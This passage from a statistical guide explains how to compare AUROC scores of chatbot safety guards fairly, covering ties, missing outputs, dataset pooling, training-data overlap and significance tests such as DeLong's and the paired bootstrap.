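The positive class and the direction of the score must match too. Guard A has an AUROC of 0.825 for separating unsafe items from safe ones and 0.64 for separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones, so a table should list these in different columns. *VERA* (2026), a paper on language models that judge answers, reserves the plain term "AUROC" for how well its own score ranks correct verdicts above incorrect ones. It calls the others "softmax-confidence AUROC" and "verbalized-confidence AUROC". Tables of guards could avoid confusion with similar labels, such as "token-score AUROC" and "verdict-only AUROC".

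### Similar score resolution

In an example from Hanley and McNeil, a radiologist rated 109 brain scans on five levels, from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to them had an area of 0.911, a difference Hanley and McNeil attribute to the coarse scale. If the radiologist had reported only whether each scan was at least "probably abnormal", the AUROC would have been 0.819. If an evaluator compared that 0.819 with another radiologist's five-level AUROC, the difference would mostly reflect the rating scales they used.

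Praharaj and Kasundra avoided such a comparison in their tests of Llama Guard. They reported AUROC only for the methods that gave a probability and left the column blank for labels from ordinary generation.

It isn't obvious how similar two guards' score resolutions must be for their AUROCs to be comparable. One way to decide is to compute the pessimistic and optimistic areas that Fawcett described, which count every tied pair as wrong and as right, respectively. If the reported score comes from a finer one by merging values without reordering them, the finer score's AUROC must lie between these two areas.

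For Guard A's verdicts, the range is 0.60 to 0.95. Guard B's AUROC of 0.80 is well inside that range, so we can't tell from the verdicts which guard ranks the items better. With full scores, Guard A has one tied pair and a range of 0.80 to 0.85, and Guard B has no ties. The whole gap between the guards still comes from that pair, which Guard A ties and Guard B orders wrongly.

The width of the range equals the share of tied pairs, so if 1% of pairs are tied, the AUROC can move by at most 0.005 in either direction. If the ranges of two guards don't overlap, ties don't affect which guard has the higher AUROC on this test set. If they do overlap, the evaluator should compare the guards at matched false positive rates instead.

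### Missing and unparsed outputs

Guards sometimes time out, refuse to answer or write something the software can't parse. Suppose Guard A fails in one of these ways on the unsafe item that would have scored 0.30.

| Treatment of the missing score | Guard A's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Drop the item | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| Score it as 1, the highest | 19/20 = 0.95 |
| Score it as 0, the lowest | 14/20 = 0.70 |

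Guard B's AUROC of 0.80 is higher than one of these results and lower than the other two, so which guard looks better depends on a single missing output. The effect is exaggerated here because there are only nine items, but a guard that fails on 2% of unsafe items could still gain or lose up to 0.02 of AUROC. Failures may also be more common on long or strangely formatted attacks.

Dropping the items that a guard fails to answer is often the worst choice, because it rewards the guard for failing on hard ones. Restricting the comparison to items that both guards answered removes the difference in test sets, but it may remove the prompts that attackers would use. I wouldn't call any one rule correct for every service.

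A reasonable default is to score missing outputs the way the live service would treat them. If the service blocks content when the guard fails, a missing output gets the highest score, which tends to raise the guard's AUROC when the item is unsafe and lower it when the item is safe. The evaluator should apply the same rule to every guard and report the number of failures. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* follows a similar principle for whole results, showing a missing benchmark score as a dash, never as 0.

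Some missing outputs look like ordinary scores. For example, WildGuard writes "Harmful request:" before its first verdict, so software that read the first generated token would still return a number for every prompt, even though the label tokens have almost no probability there. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, checks for this by recording the total probability of the two label tokens at the position where the software reads the verdict. If the total isn't close to 1, the study treats the run as a format failure rather than a result.

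### One area per dataset

When a comparison uses several datasets, the evaluator can compute one AUROC per dataset or pool all the scores and compute a single AUROC. Pooling adds pairs in which the unsafe item comes from one dataset and the safe item from another, and these pairs can raise or lower the AUROC substantially.

Suppose a guard gives the unsafe items in one dataset scores of 0.40 and 0.30 and the safe items 0.10 and 0.05. In a second dataset, with longer prompts, it gives the unsafe items 0.95 and 0.90 and the safe items 0.70 and 0.60. The AUROC is 1 in each dataset. But both unsafe items in the first dataset score below both safe items in the second, so when the datasets are pooled, the guard ranks 4 of the 16 unsafe-safe pairs in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0.75.

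Pooling can also make a useless guard look good. Suppose a guard scores every item in one dataset 0.8 and every item in another 0.2. The first dataset has 90 unsafe and 10 safe items, and the second has 10 unsafe and 90 safe items. The AUROC is 0.5 on each dataset, since all its items have the same score. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, because the mostly unsafe dataset has the higher score.

*Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, by Forman and Scholz, describes the same problem in cross-validation, which splits a dataset into parts and tests a separately trained classifier on each. Pooling the scores assumes that the classifiers are calibrated to one another, which researchers who report AUROC usually don't intend to test. In the paper's example with four parts, the scores of two classifiers were shifted far from the rest, and the pooled AUROC was only 0.80. Even within WEKA, a machine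 learning toolkit, one interface pooled the scores and another averaged the separate AUROCs.

Pairs from different groups matter to a service that applies one threshold to all its traffic. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) compute AUROCs on such pairs in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, which studies classifiers that may give comments higher toxicity scores just for mentioning an identity group. One AUROC compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't, and it falls when the classifier scores the harmless comments too high. Another compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't, and it falls when the classifier scores the toxic comments too low.

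An evaluator could compute the same two areas for guards, with languages or datasets in place of identity groups. These areas would show whether one threshold can work for all of them. A single pooled area can't show this because it mixes the relevant pairs with all the others. For the headline figure, it's better to average the separate areas. Artificial Analysis gives its three datasets equal weight when it averages F1, because ToxicChat supplies 70% of the prompts and would otherwise dominate the result.

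### Training on the test set

A guard trained on the test items may rank them well because it has memorized them. *GuardNet* (2026), a paper on small detectors for attacks on chatbots, reports that a detector called protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, which it had not been trained on. The paper attributes the drop to a failure to generalize.

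That may be only part of the explanation. JBB-Behaviors pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones. The harmful requests are direct, and protectai-v2 is a prompt-injection detector, so its policy may not cover most of them. F1 is also measured at a single threshold, so the AUROC could be well above zero even though the F1 is zero. The contrast is still a good reason to distrust a perfect score on an overlapping set.

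Removing the overlapping items helps, but the evaluator has to do it for every guard. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces a guard against attacks on chatbots, rescored it on the S-Eval attack set after removing a contaminated category. Recall fell from 0.806 to 0.784. The paper notes that the removal also changed the mix of attacks, and that it has no corrected scores for competing guards. The 0.784 therefore can't be compared with the competitors' original scores.

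A guard can also gain a subtler advantage by training on other items from the dataset it is tested on. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) uses cross-validation to test a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks on 16 public benchmarks. Each prompt is scored by a version of the detector trained on other prompts, most of them from the same benchmarks. The detector can therefore still learn each benchmark's style, and competitors whose published scores appear in the comparison may not have had that chance. To check for this, Goehausen and Sousa also leave one benchmark at a time out of training. The detector did much worse than average on one left-out benchmark with unusual role-playing prompts. The results on left-out benchmarks are fairer for comparing the detector with outside guards.

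### Scales and calibration can differ

AUROC depends only on the order of a guard's scores, so comparing two guards' AUROCs doesn't require a common scale or calibrated scores. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) makes the same point about choosing a fixed number of answers for a person to review.

Calibration matters when someone reads a score as a probability or applies one guard's threshold to another. At a threshold of 0.5, Guard A has a recall of 0.75 and Guard B has a recall of 0.50, even though they can catch equally many unsafe items at the same false positive rate.

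### Testing whether the difference is real

Even a fair comparison can give the wrong order by chance. Hanley and McNeil provide a formula for the standard error of an area A from m unsafe and n safe items:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}$$

Q₁ is the chance that two random unsafe items both outscore one random safe item, and Q₂ is the chance that one random unsafe item outscores two random safe ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them by

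$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

With 100 items in each class, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.023, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.86 to 0.94. With 1,000 in each class, the standard error is about 0.007. These standard errors come from an approximation that assumes a particular shape for the score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that other shapes changed the result very little.

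Detecting a small difference between two guards' AUROCs requires a large test set. According to Hanley and McNeil's table, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 960 items of each class per guard for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.90 and 0.925, if each guard gets its own sample.

Testing both guards on the same items is much more efficient, because a hard prompt tends to lower both areas and has less effect on the difference. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), takes this correlation into account. If r is the correlation between the two areas, the standard error of their difference is

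$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

If both standard errors are 0.023, the standard error of the difference is 0.032 when r is 0 and 0.014 when r is 0.8. Estimating r requires both guards' scores for every item. A reader who has only the two published areas has to assume r is 0, which usually overstates the uncertainty.

The paired bootstrap avoids the formulas:

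1. Draw m unsafe and n safe items at random from the test set, putting each item back after drawing it.
2. Compute both guards' AUROCs on this same draw and record the difference.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the differences as a 95% interval.

If the interval excludes 0, chance in the choice of test items is unlikely to explain the gap. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) use 2,000 bootstrap draws by default in *pROC* and say that 10,000 give a fair estimate of the second significant digit. Their test divides the observed difference in AUROC by the standard deviation of the bootstrap differences.

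DeLong's test gets a similar result without resampling. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains that the test divides the difference between the two guards' AUROCs by an estimate of that difference's standard error. The estimate comes from each item's average credit, which is the credit the unsafe item earns in each unsafe-safe pair, averaged over all the pairs that include the item.

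| Item | Guard A's average credit | Guard B's average credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1 and 0.8 | 1, 1 and 0.8 | 0 |
| Unsafe item 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Safe items 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0 |
| Safe item 3 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Safe items 4 and 5 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

The variance of the four differences for unsafe items is 0.0025, and that of the five for safe items is 0.003125. Dividing each by its number of items and adding the results gives

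$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0025}{4} + \frac{0.003125}{5}} \approx 0.035, \qquad z = \frac{0.825 - 0.80}{0.035} \approx 0.71$$

A z of 0.71 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.48, so there is no evidence that Guard A ranks better. Nine items are far too few for the normal approximation, so the example only shows the arithmetic. Pairing reduced the standard error, which would have been about 0.23 if the same two areas had come from separate samples.

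*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* points out that DeLong's test assumes two fixed models and a common test sample that is independent of their training data. A significant result is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between two guards if the test set contains training data from either one. The test also can't compare partial areas under the curve, for which Robin and colleagues use the bootstrap.

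Many guard test sets contain several rewritten versions of the same attack, which aren't independent items. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, a study of eye disease, had a similar problem with a dataset that contained two eyes per patient, so its bootstrap drew patients and kept both of their images together. For guards, the bootstrap can draw original prompts and keep all the versions of each one together. The eye study also corrected its p-values for the number of comparisons. Fourteen guards make 91 pairs, so even if all the guards were equally good, we would expect four or five pairs to differ at the 5% level.

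Estimating a low false positive rate (FPR) takes more data than estimating AUROC. If a fixed threshold flags one of 100 safe items, the measured FPR is 1%, but the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If it flags 10 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 0.5% to 1.8%.

### Choosing the comparison

Before running the test, the evaluator should decide on the items, labels, inputs, score direction and rule for missing outputs, and remove any items the guards are known to have trained on. The right comparison then depends on which outputs the guards make available.

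| Available outputs | What to compare | How to test the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained scores from every guard | AUROC on each dataset | DeLong's test or paired bootstrap |
| Fine-grained scores from some guards, coarse scores or verdicts from others | Recall at the coarse guard's false positive rate | Paired bootstrap that chooses the threshold again in each draw |
| Only verdicts | True and false positive rates | McNemar's test, separately for unsafe and safe items |

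With fine-grained scores, AUROC is a fair summary, but the evaluator should also report recall at a false positive rate the service can accept. Gulati and Wunder compared two scores for finding a model's wrong answers to math problems. For one model, a paired comparison found no clear difference in AUROC, but when a team could review only 5% of the answers, one score found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. The evaluator has to choose the false positive rate in advance, because the result can depend on it. In a medical example from Robin and colleagues, two predictors were about equal at low false positive rates (p = 0.8) but clearly different at high true positive rates (p = 0.005).

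If one guard is coarse, the evaluator can compare the two guards at the coarse guard's operating point. Guard A's verdicts have an FPR of 0.20, so the evaluator sets Guard B's threshold to give the same FPR and then compares recall. For a guard with several severity levels, the evaluator can repeat this at each level. If no threshold gives exactly the same FPR, Guard B's recall at the nearest points on either side gives a range for the comparison.

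Ideally, the threshold comes from separate validation data. Goehausen and Sousa match their detector to each competitor's published FPR using the test rows themselves, and they acknowledge that this slightly inflates the detector's F1. For example, Guard B reaches a recall of 0.75 at an FPR of 0.20 only with a threshold above 0.42 and no higher than 0.45, a narrow range that a threshold chosen on other data could easily miss. When a competitor published no FPR, Goehausen and Sousa used 1% instead. Those results are not matched comparisons, and the paper marks them separately.

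An evaluator who has only verdicts can say that one guard is better at the tested settings if it catches more unsafe items without flagging more safe ones. Guard A meets this condition against Guard B at a threshold of 0.5. If one guard catches more unsafe items but also flags more safe ones, the choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The evaluator can use McNemar's test to check whether one guard is right on significantly more of the items on which the two disagree. Guards A and B disagree on only one item, so their verdicts give almost no evidence about which is better.

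Each published number should come with enough detail for a reader to check these conditions:

- the dataset, its revision, and the numbers of unsafe and safe items
- the labeling rule, and the policy and prompt given to the guard
- the guard's version, the confidence source and the exact formula for the unsafe score, including how it combines harm categories
- the positive class and the direction of the score
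- the share of tied pairs between unsafe and safe items
- the number of missing or unparsed outputs and how the evaluator scored them
- the area for each dataset, with a 95% interval for the difference between guards
- at least one operating point, with its threshold, both error rates and how the evaluator chose it
- any known overlap with the guard's training data

Publishing the score and reference label for every item would be even better, because other researchers could then recompute the AUROCs, apply a different rule for missing outputs and run a paired test against a new guard.
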